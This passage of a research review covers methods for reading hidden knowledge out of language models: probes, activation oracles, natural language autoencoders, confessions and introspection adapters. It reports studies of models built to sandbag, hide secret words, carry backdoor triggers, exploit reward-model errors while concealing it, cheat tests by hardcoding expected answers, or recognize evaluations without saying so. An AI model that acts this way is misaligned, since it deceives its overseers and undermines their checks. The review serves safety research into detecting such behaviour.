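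A small language model for code is trained to predict the measurements, as ARC's predictor is trained to forecast footage. The task is then to distinguish programs in which the diamond is really there from programs that only make it look that way, without labels showing which are which. Roger and colleagues provide 5,000 trusted programs, built from 29 simple templates that never fool the sensors, and 20,000 untrusted ones, which also use 76 harder templates. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all the measurements are positive although the diamond is gone. The score is the AUROC for ranking genuine cases above fake ones.

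Three other datasets have the same structure:

| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden fact | AUROC for predicting single measurements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | Is the diamond in the list? | 0.97 | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Three checks by an auditor | Did an AI really earn the required profit? | 0.92 | Probes beat baselines but stayed far below a probe trained on the truth |
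| Text properties | Three traits of a rewritten text | Did the text meet a certain condition? | 0.84 | Smaller gains |
| Function correctness | Results of test cases | Is the program correct? | 0.77 | Nothing beat the simplest baselines |

Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the diamond result. Where they discuss that dataset, they write that no technique came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but in their summary and discussion they say the best techniques almost matched it.

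One successful technique trains a probe on failed tampering. If a robber fools only two of the three sensors, the measurements disagree, which shows that something is wrong. The probe learns to separate such cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also detect tampering that succeeds completely. The technique worked best on the stories, and it beat simple baselines on the text properties. The datasets for text properties and function correctness contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, which may explain some of the weaker results.

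These probes leave the model that predicts the measurements unchanged. Another technique retrains the whole network, so anyone using it would need a separate copy for the original job. Nobody optimized the programs to evade detection, whereas the SmartVault's search would favour any plan that evaded it.

### Later tests of truth probes

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on newer models and on data with distracting features. In one test, Llama 3.1 models received pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, sometimes with a statement that a character agreed with one of them. Adding that statement lowered the accuracy of most methods, including CCS and probes trained on easy questions, by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5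 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were accurate, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

Another test measured how well the methods picked out malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were harmless ones. Only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It was a probe trained on a different task, comparing numbers, and it reached 0.87 on the larger Llama but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Canavan and colleagues found no method that was reliable on any of their three challenges. They warn that a failure could go unnoticed in real use, because people use these methods where they can't check the answers.

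Studies of probes trained with labels disagree about how widely a single "truth direction" applies. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally fail on new tasks, though some pairs of tasks are exceptions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated versions of those facts was close to zero, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in middle layers. A test on medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*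 (2026), confirms that negation and a change of source material cause probes to fail, while a change in language style does little harm.

A failed probe doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses evidence that a new context rotates and rescales the direction that represents truth without destroying it. A probe trained in too narrow a range of contexts then measures the wrong direction. Training on more varied contexts could help, but ARC's problem concerns contexts in which nobody has labels.

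### Planted errors and acquired knowledge

A quirky model gets most of its knowledge, including what it knows about Nairobi, from ordinary text. Fine-tuning adds the habit of answering wrongly for Bob, but it also rewards correct answers for Alice to the same kind of question in the same format. This encourages the network to compute the correct answer in a form close to its output. Johnston and colleagues often saw their models learn to answer correctly before learning to answer differently for Bob. A probe on a middle layer may therefore be detecting a finished answer that later layers change. Nobody trains the SmartVault's predictor to report where the diamond is, so its knowledge may be much harder to read. The best probe's performance also depended on the fine-tuning method. It recovered 76% of the gap in models fine-tuned with LoRA but 69% when fine-tuning changed all the weights.

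The quirky models also don't test whether a reporter is a direct translator or a human simulator. The experiments separate the truth from the model's output, but every correct answer in the 12 datasets is one that a well-informed person would give, so a human simulator that ignored Bob would have passed. The vault programs are a better test of this, because a reporter that relies on the measurements gets the fakes wrong. Also, if the model there learns to track the diamond, it does so only because that helps it predict the measurements. But nobody can be sure it tracks the diamond in every program.

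Some later test models hide things they had to infer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appears in neither its training data nor its prompt. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. Such a secret is closer to knowledge a model acquires by itself, though training still created it.

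Natural cases would be more convincing, but they are hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and that the workarounds proposed so far are not enough on their own. Mallen and colleagues mention a harder case, which they did not test, where a model never relies on the truth but happens to answer correctly every question people can check.

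## Separate models that answer questions about activations (2024–2026)

Because a probe answers only one fixed question, researchers began in 2024 to use a second language model instead. This model, called an activation decoder, takes in activations from the original model along with a question in ordinary words, and writes an answer. The original model runs as usual while the experimenter records its activations, so its outputs don't change. However, researchers must train and run a second model, and most decoders receive activations from only one layer, which limits what they can detect about the original.

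### Activations in place of words

Before its first layer, a language model turns each word fragment, or token, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then adds to that list without changing its length. If the decoder is a copy of the original, an activation from a middle layer is therefore the right size to go where an embedding would normally go. Two earlier methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, inserted activations into an untrained copy and let it put them into words. The results were brittle, because activations from middle layers look quite unlike the embeddings that a model normally starts from. In work first released in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained the copy to handle the difference. Their procedure has five steps:

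1. Write a prompt that combines an instruction with an ordinary question, such as "Imagine you are a pirate" and "What color is the sky?".
2. Run the original model on the text and record its activations at layer 15.
3. Have another language model write questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
4. Insert the recorded activations into the decoder where the embeddings would go, followed by the question.
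5. Adjust an adapter on the decoder to make the written answer more probable.

The loss in the last step is the usual one for language models. If the answer consists of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, it is

L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | activations, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁).

Suppose "Like a pirate" is three tokens and the decoder gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The loss is 1.61 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 2.41 nats. Training lowers the loss by changing the decoder's adapter, without changing the original model.

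If the decoder always received the activations at the instruction, it could answer merely by detecting traces of the word "pirate" in them. For some examples, Pan and colleagues therefore insert only the activations at the question about the sky. These also carry information about the instruction, because a language model's attention mechanism passes information from earlier positions to later ones. The full dataset has 16,732 examples, in which the original model receives a goal, a persona or some facts.

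To test the decoder, Pan and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to pretend to be a famous person and hid this instruction from the decoder. The decoder received only Llama's activations on the user's messages, while GPT-4 could read the whole conversation, including the replies. When all 25 candidates were scientists, the decoder's accuracy was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. With a more varied list, it was 2.7 points higher. In one case, the assistant was playing Claude Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker, and only the decoder could tell that it was Shannon rather than Alan Turing.

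The decoder therefore had information that wasn't in the visible conversation. But the original model had read Shannon's name in its instructions shortly before, so the test shows only that a decoder can use activations at one part of a text to recover words from another part. ARC's problem is about things a model has worked out for itself.

Pan and colleagues also use their decoder to change the original model. They choose an answer they would like to be true, such as that the model is unbiased, and adjust the original's weights until the decoder gives that answer. This adjustment can change the original's outputs.

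### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted a decoder that could answer questions very different from those it was trained on. They kept the *LatentQA* data and added two kinds of task, for a total of about a million examples.

| Task | Example of a question | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, from *LatentQA* | What is the assistant's tone? | The instructions that the original received |
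| Classification, from seven existing datasets | Is this statement true? | The datasets' labels |
| Context prediction | Which ten tokens came before these? | The text itself |

About 600,000 of the examples are for context prediction, in which the oracle receives activations at 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can provide more examples.

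Karvonen and colleagues also changed how the activations enter the decoder. The oracle's prompt names the layer, then has a row of question marks as placeholders, and ends with the question. After the oracle's second layer, the list of numbers h at each placeholder becomes

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the activation from the original and ‖h‖ is the length of h as a vector. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 200), then ‖h‖ is 5 and h′ is (3, 9). Only the direction of v matters, so the oracle can accept activations of very different sizes. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h outright, as in *LatentQA*, the numbers grew out of control during training.

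The oracle is an adapter on the original model's weights. Training it took 10 hours on one GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours for Llama 3.3 70B, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train those models.

The main tests used the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues: twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B that each hint at a different secret word, the copies that deny knowing the user's gender, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows coded instructions it won't reveal. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on activations from the ordinary model, then gave it activations from the test models and asked one direct question. For the secret words, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three tasks, the oracle matched or beat the strongest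 method that used no internals, which was to make the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is…".

Another test used knowledge that existed only in a model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then recorded the models' activations on the prompt "My name is" followed by one of the names. The oracles had to answer questions about that person from the activations, such as their favourite food. Oracles for the open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The fine-tuned models answered open questions correctly more than 80% of the time, so the oracles missed most of what the models could report. Some of those facts may not have been in the recorded activations, since a model may retrieve them only when asked.

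The oracles could also interpret inputs that were absent from their training. Karvonen and colleagues took models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice and inserted the difference between their activations before and after fine-tuning into an oracle. An AI agent that read the oracle's descriptions could usually identify the subject of the advice, such as risky finance. The agent's average score was 2 out of 5, the same as with a specialized method that needed tuning for each task. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model.

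### A wider view of the original

An oracle's success can depend on which layer the activations come from. On one 27-billion-parameter model, an oracle found 6% of secret words with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. An auditor who gets no useful answer may have used activations from the wrong layer.

Choi, Huang and colleagues addressed this in *Scaling activation oracles to trillion-parameter models* (August 2026). *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes their method, which takes activations from every layer of the original model and patches each into the matching layer of the oracle. Nobody has to choose a layer, and the oracle doesn't have to interpret middle-layer activations in its early layers. However, using every layer does not make the oracle complete or reliable. An activation oracle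 scored an AUROC of 0.796 in a comparison with a model that answers questions about itself, which a later section describes.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried a smaller change, using five neighbouring layers instead of one. They gained more by replacing the *LatentQA* examples, many of which ask for details that the activations probably don't contain. An oracle can reduce its loss on such questions only by guessing, so training on them may teach it to invent answers.

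To make their new examples, Bauer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split the original model's written reasoning into two parts. Claude then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the activations there. Changing only this dataset raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. They describe the improvement in the oracle's abilities as marginal, though its answers became more specific and contained fewer made-up details.

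### Descriptions that another model can turn back into activations

All these decoders learn from examples whose answers somebody already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do most of the training without such answers. Their system, developed at Anthropic, consists of two language models. A verbalizer receives one activation, h, and writes a description of it, z. A reconstructor receives only z and has to produce the activation again. Training minimizes the average squared error

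L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained, 1 − L/E‖h − h̄‖², in which h̄ is the average activation. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions at 0.15 from the true activations, the share is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely. If both models start as plain copies of the original, the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this first stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations,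 and reinforcement learning raises the figure to 60–80%.

ARC considered a similar arrangement during its 2022 prize contest and objected that a reporter could hide information in its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the wording probably contained little hidden information. The tests do not rule out ARC's harder counterexample, in which a reporter encodes information in its choice of facts, because a translation keeps the same facts.

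The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly the same throughout training. Removing a true statement from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Statements were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

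Some descriptions do correspond to information that affects the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the change was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although this worked only about half the time and some lines made little sense.

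A larger test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit known errors in a reward model, a system that scores replies during training, and to conceal that it did so. An AI agent with access to the verbalizer's descriptions could find the cause of the model's odd habits without seeing any of its training data. Agents without the descriptions did not do so reliably. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the test model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge, and the activations may only have prompted it. The choice of layer mattered, as expected if the activations contribute something. A system trained on a later layer often mentioned individual habits but never their common cause.

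The verbalizer takes no question, so its descriptions can't be swayed by a question that suggests a plausible answer, but people also can't ask it about a particular fact. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers to answer questions, changes in wording moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction. Oracles that began with context prediction instead often did about as well and took less compute to train. Running the system also takes a lot of compute, because each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens. Describing every position in a 10,000-token text would mean generating about five million tokens.

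### Telling a reading from a guess

Because a decoder is a capable language model, it can answer correctly without having read anything of interest in the activations. It may reconstruct the text that the original model was processing and answer as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion, and a decoder that relies on it resembles ARC's human simulator. A decoder may also ignore the activations and answer from its own knowledge.

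In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) designed tests that separate these possibilities. They used the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3, mostly the 32-billion-parameter version.

| Possible source of the answer | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle's own knowledge | Ask the same question without inserting activations | On some politically sensitive topics, the oracle revealed more without them |
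| The text of the conversation | Give the text to an ordinary copy of the model | The copy did about as well as the oracle on most sensitive prompts, and sometimes better |
| The words where the activations come from | Keep those words and change what the original knows | The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases |
| Words shortly before that point | Change an earlier step in the original's reasoning | Each time the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before that point |

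The political topics are a natural case of hidden knowledge, since Qwen3 knows facts about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the persecution of Falun Gong but refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The oracle always distinguished such prompts from harmless ones and could describe what the model was leaving out. But the oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3 that knew the same facts, and its training had weakened the censorship, so its answers did not show that it had read anything from the other copy's activations. Censored models are therefore a poor test of a decoder unless the decoder lacks the censored facts.

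For the test with identical words, Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They took activations at phrases that appeared in the solutions to both, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the complete problems. In another test, it had to predict the answer to a sum before the original model wrote it. It kept answering "10" and "12", even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369.

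An AI judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers to 77 questions about reasoning in mathematics, physics and logic as vague or generic. When the oracle was asked why the original model was about to change course in a calculation, about 10% of its answers were specific and correct. This fell to about 5% after removing cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

The oracle did detect one change that a language model reading the text missed. Jakkli and colleagues had added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the original model's activations, too little to visibly affect its writing. The oracle also reconstructed preceding tokens better than a model given only the words at the chosen positions. The conference version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations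 and tasks that text inversion cannot solve.

Bauer and colleagues argue that part of the poor performance came from the scoring. Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question, so counting correct answers can make them look useless even when they give "yes" a higher probability in the right cases. On a test for sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to please the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. Scoring doesn't explain all of the poor performance, because Jakkli and colleagues measured AUROC on their own sycophancy test and found only 0.60. The number of activations also matters. When Bauer and colleagues gave the oracle the last 50 positions instead of one, its average score for explaining why a model would change course rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5, which was higher than the score of an ordinary copy of the model that read the full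 text.

Testing with secret words avoids most of these problems. Twenty test models, each with a different secret word, can receive the same prompt, and a decoder that reads their activations should give twenty different answers. The decoder can't work out which answer belongs to which model from the prompt or its general knowledge. However, the activations should come from the prompt or an unrelated reply, because a reply that contains hints may let any good reader guess the word.

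### How far to trust an answer

An oracle gives wrong answers as readily as right ones, even on secret words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five methods for getting a confidence score that matches how often the oracle is right. It uses 6,000 samples for each method on each of four oracles, which were for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The oracles found between 17% and 65% of the secret words.

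Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not work on any of the models. In one case, it gave 100% for both the correct word, "blue", and a wrong one. On the largest Qwen model, its stated confidence was higher on average when it was wrong. Sampling twenty answers and counting how many agreed worked much better. In the same case, this gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. Five secret words with known answers were enough to find a good level of randomness for the sampling. With more known answers, rescaling the probability that the oracle assigned to its answer worked about as well and needed only one answer instead of twenty.

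The most accurate method requires a list of possible answers, so the auditor must already know much of what there is to find. Torrielli and colleagues had the oracle score all 20 candidate words and took the most probable. This improved accuracy on every oracle, more than doubling it in some cases, and produced the confidence scores that best separated right answers from wrong ones. When the oracle answers in free text instead, general words such as "secret" take probability away from the correct word.

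Bauer and colleagues also used agreement, but to discard doubtful answers. Their oracle named 46.6% of the secret words correctly. When they kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. The correct answers they kept made up 18.3% of all cases, so the filter removed about three fifths of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones. A discarded answer is not evidence that the model had no secret.

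Agreement among an oracle's samples doesn't reveal an error that the oracle makes consistently. If it answered "12" to every sum, all its samples would agree. The calibration results also come from a task with known answers, so an auditor would have to assume that they carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Decoders that learn not to report a concept

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations made it worse at examining that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. They then compared these oracles with one trained on the ordinary model.

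| Activations used to train the oracle | Exact word found | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that gave hints and were trained only on the secret-word game. Every oracle did worse on models that refused to discuss the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

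A probe could still detect the hidden word inside the oracle that failed to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to changes in the oracle's middle and later layers, which turn information from the activations into an answer. A plausible explanation is that every activation used in training contained a trace of the hidden word, but almost none of the correct answers mentioned it, so the oracle learned to leave it out.

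Hidden knowledge that affects everything a model does could therefore be the easiest for such an oracle to ignore. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model would avoid this if that version lacked the knowledge, but there may be no such version if the model acquired the knowledge during its initial training on text. The safest test would be to plant another secret in the same way and check whether the oracle can find it, though this would not guarantee that the oracle could find the real one.

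### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers want to use decoders to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use, and a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. To look for this in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each reply and flagged the reply if the decoder's description at any of them referred to an evaluation. This method flagged 4% of the ordinary coding sessions used for comparison and more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.

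Nobody knows what the model recognized in these cases, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions and checked whether the rate moved as expected. It generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested and fell when they pushed the other way. This supports using the rate to compare groups of conversations, but doesn't show that the descriptions are right about any one conversation. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own writing did.

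Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a test model to check individual cases. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on more than 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training suppressed discussion of tests and the sign in the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers, so the experimenters had a readable label for each answer.

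When the prompt identified the model as a member of the invented family, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and in 14.8% of answers to messages from real users. On harmful requests from another benchmark, it appeared in 5.0% of answers, but in 94.3% when the prompt added that the conversation was an evaluation. The model therefore links the sign to being tested, but when the prompt doesn't mention an evaluation, it relies mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

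Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested an Activation Oracle, ten probes and 22 measures based on a method that translates activations into likely words. They built them all on the ordinary Qwen model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, with the two options in both orders, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. No method was consistently better than chance.

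The sign is a proxy for awareness, and the model might sometimes add it in response to an exam-like format without holding a real belief. Even so, the model must compute something before it writes the sign, and a reliable decoder should find it. Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, which succeeded with Opus 4.6 in comparing groups of conversations rather than identifying individual ones.

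## Adapters and added reports that make a model describe itself (2025–2026)

Several groups have trained a model to report on itself, rather than training a separate decoder to learn what its activations mean. They either train the model's own weights so that it writes an extra report, or add an adapter that they switch on for questions. These designs come closer to ARC's specification because the same network performs the original task and answers the questions.

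Most of the newer designs, however, get a model to answer questions about its own behaviour rather than about facts in the world, which is what ARC wanted, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. In the SmartVault, the equivalent question would be "Do you ever tamper with cameras?" A truthful "yes" would warn the owner about the system without identifying the plans that involve tampering.

### A report with its own reward

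OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an extra report called a confession, which a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes in response to a further message after it has answered a user. The confession lists the stated and implied instructions the answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the actual length. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

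OpenAI trains both the answer and the confession by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that get a high reward more likely. The answer's reward depends on its correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A separate judge model scores only the confession, and only for honesty. If a bad answer wrongly gets a high reward from its judge, the model keeps that reward and can get another by admitting the deception in its confession. If a single reward covered both outputs, an admission could lower it, and training would teach the model to hide its mistakes.

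The confession judge can also make mistakes. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty should still be the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests with a trick. Training favours the trick. A false denial might then fool the confession judge half the time too, but the model can also show the judge exactly how the trick works. Training favours honesty if

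P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial).

OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge, which was bad at counting words, to set both rewards. As training went on, the judge missed more of the answers that broke the length rule, because the model had learned tricks such as the numbers in brackets. But the model's confessions became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly every violation. Checking a specific admission was easier for the judge than finding the violation on its own.

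The inequality could fail in the cases that worried ARC most. If a plan fakes the footage through a mechanism the judge doesn't understand, denying the fakery is consistent with everything the judge can see, while admitting it seems to contradict that evidence. Training would then favour the answer a human simulator gives. The word-count experiment doesn't test this, since anyone can count the words in a sentence once they know where to look.

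On average across OpenAI's stress tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. This change could reflect greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty. Confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), where the prompt told the model it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Most of the failed confessions were borderline cases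 where the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

The confession and the main answer receive separate rewards, so nothing in the confession affects the answer's reward. But the same weights produce both, so training the confession can still change the model's later answers. OpenAI compared the model with a control trained the same way without confessions, but its announcement includes no figures for how the main answers differed.

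### One adapter for many fine-tuned models

Developers can switch off an adapter to restore the model's original outputs. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used an adapter to make a fine-tuned model describe what fine-tuning had changed. This would help when the training data are secret or too large to inspect.

Goel and colleagues needed many examples with known answers, so they fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to favour a different topic when it received a secret trigger. One copy brought up American basketball only if the user's message began with a code starting with 432. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of the copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" They tested it on the other 100 and scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, answers averaged 4.76 with the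 adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character not used in its training.

Another adapter learned to state the headline behind 100 invented news stories on which a copy had been trained, and scored 4.22. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the trigger code, but it found none of the 100 codes on any of five models. They suggest this task may be inherently harder, and offer the analogy of a program that prints "yes" only when a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. A reader can see that the program may print "yes", but can't easily work out which input would make it do so.

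Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, wanted an adapter that would work on unfamiliar behaviours. They used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training examples, and added a second stage of training:

1. Fine-tune copies of the model, each to show a known behaviour, such as playing down car safety problems.
2. Attach the shared adapter to one copy and ask a general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics.
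3. Adjust the adapter to make a correct first-person description more probable, while the copy's own weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat this across the copies.
5. Collect the adapter's descriptions of copies that it has not trained on, have another language model score them from 1 to 10, and train the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

If Δᵢ is the change that gave copy i its behaviour, the loss in the third step is

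L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)],

where M is the starting model, A is the adapter, x is the question and y is the correct description. Every copy receives the same adapter and similar questions, so a fixed answer would be wrong for nearly all of them. To reach a low loss, the adapter has to make the answer depend on Δᵢ.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the other. In some pairs, the better answer scored at least 7 and the worse one at least two points lower. Other pairs contrast the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours, to discourage the adapter from inventing plausible descriptions.

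| Kind of behaviour | Copies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
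| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as a distraction |

For most of the main tests, Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter on the first six kinds. They then applied it to models whose training had differed from that of the copies:

| Test models | With the adapter | Comparison |
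|---|---|---|
| AuditBench: 56 models trained to hide one of 14 behaviours | An AI investigator succeeded 59% of the time | 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines internals |
| Nine models that answer harmful requests written in cipher | The right behaviour was among five guesses 57.8% of the time | None |
| A model that exploits known errors in a reward model | It admitted 16 of 52 behaviours | 2 without the adapter |
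| Two models that hide their abilities | 33.0% of replies mentioned sandbagging | 15.8% for similar models that do not sandbag |

The reports were often incomplete. They revealed that the cipher models complied with harmful requests, but not that they did so in cipher. The model that exploited the reward model reported many individual habits but not their shared aim of scoring well. For the sandbagging test, Shenoy and colleagues used an adapter trained on seven kinds of behaviour, including sandbagging, and it still failed to identify which abilities the two models were hiding. But ten earlier detection methods had failed to pick out these models reliably.

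The adapter also tends to report one of the behaviours seen in training when a model has none of them. Shenoy and colleagues found this especially common with the ordinary starting model. This is a serious weakness for ARC's purpose, because ARC is interested in what an original model already knows.

They tested this more directly on two models that already had a hidden behaviour. One gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. Neither admitted its behaviour without an adapter. Adapters trained on an ordinary model made them admit it in 22% and 26% of replies. The figures fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviour was present throughout the adapter's training and training never rewarded reporting it. Bersia and Gaintseva found a similar loss in activation oracles trained on a model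 that was hiding something.

On new copies with familiar kinds of behaviour, accuracy rose with model size, from 37.7% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10%. Training on seven kinds of behaviour instead of one raised accuracy from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, accuracy rose only from 1.9% with one kind to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. Even adding a single list of numbers at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information was already accessible and that the adapter mainly prompts the model to state it.

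### An adapter for one fine-tuned model

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested a shared introspection adapter on seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a different hidden behaviour. The share of replies that reported the right behaviour ranged from 100% to zero across the versions. Where it was zero, more than 95% of the replies described a wrong behaviour.

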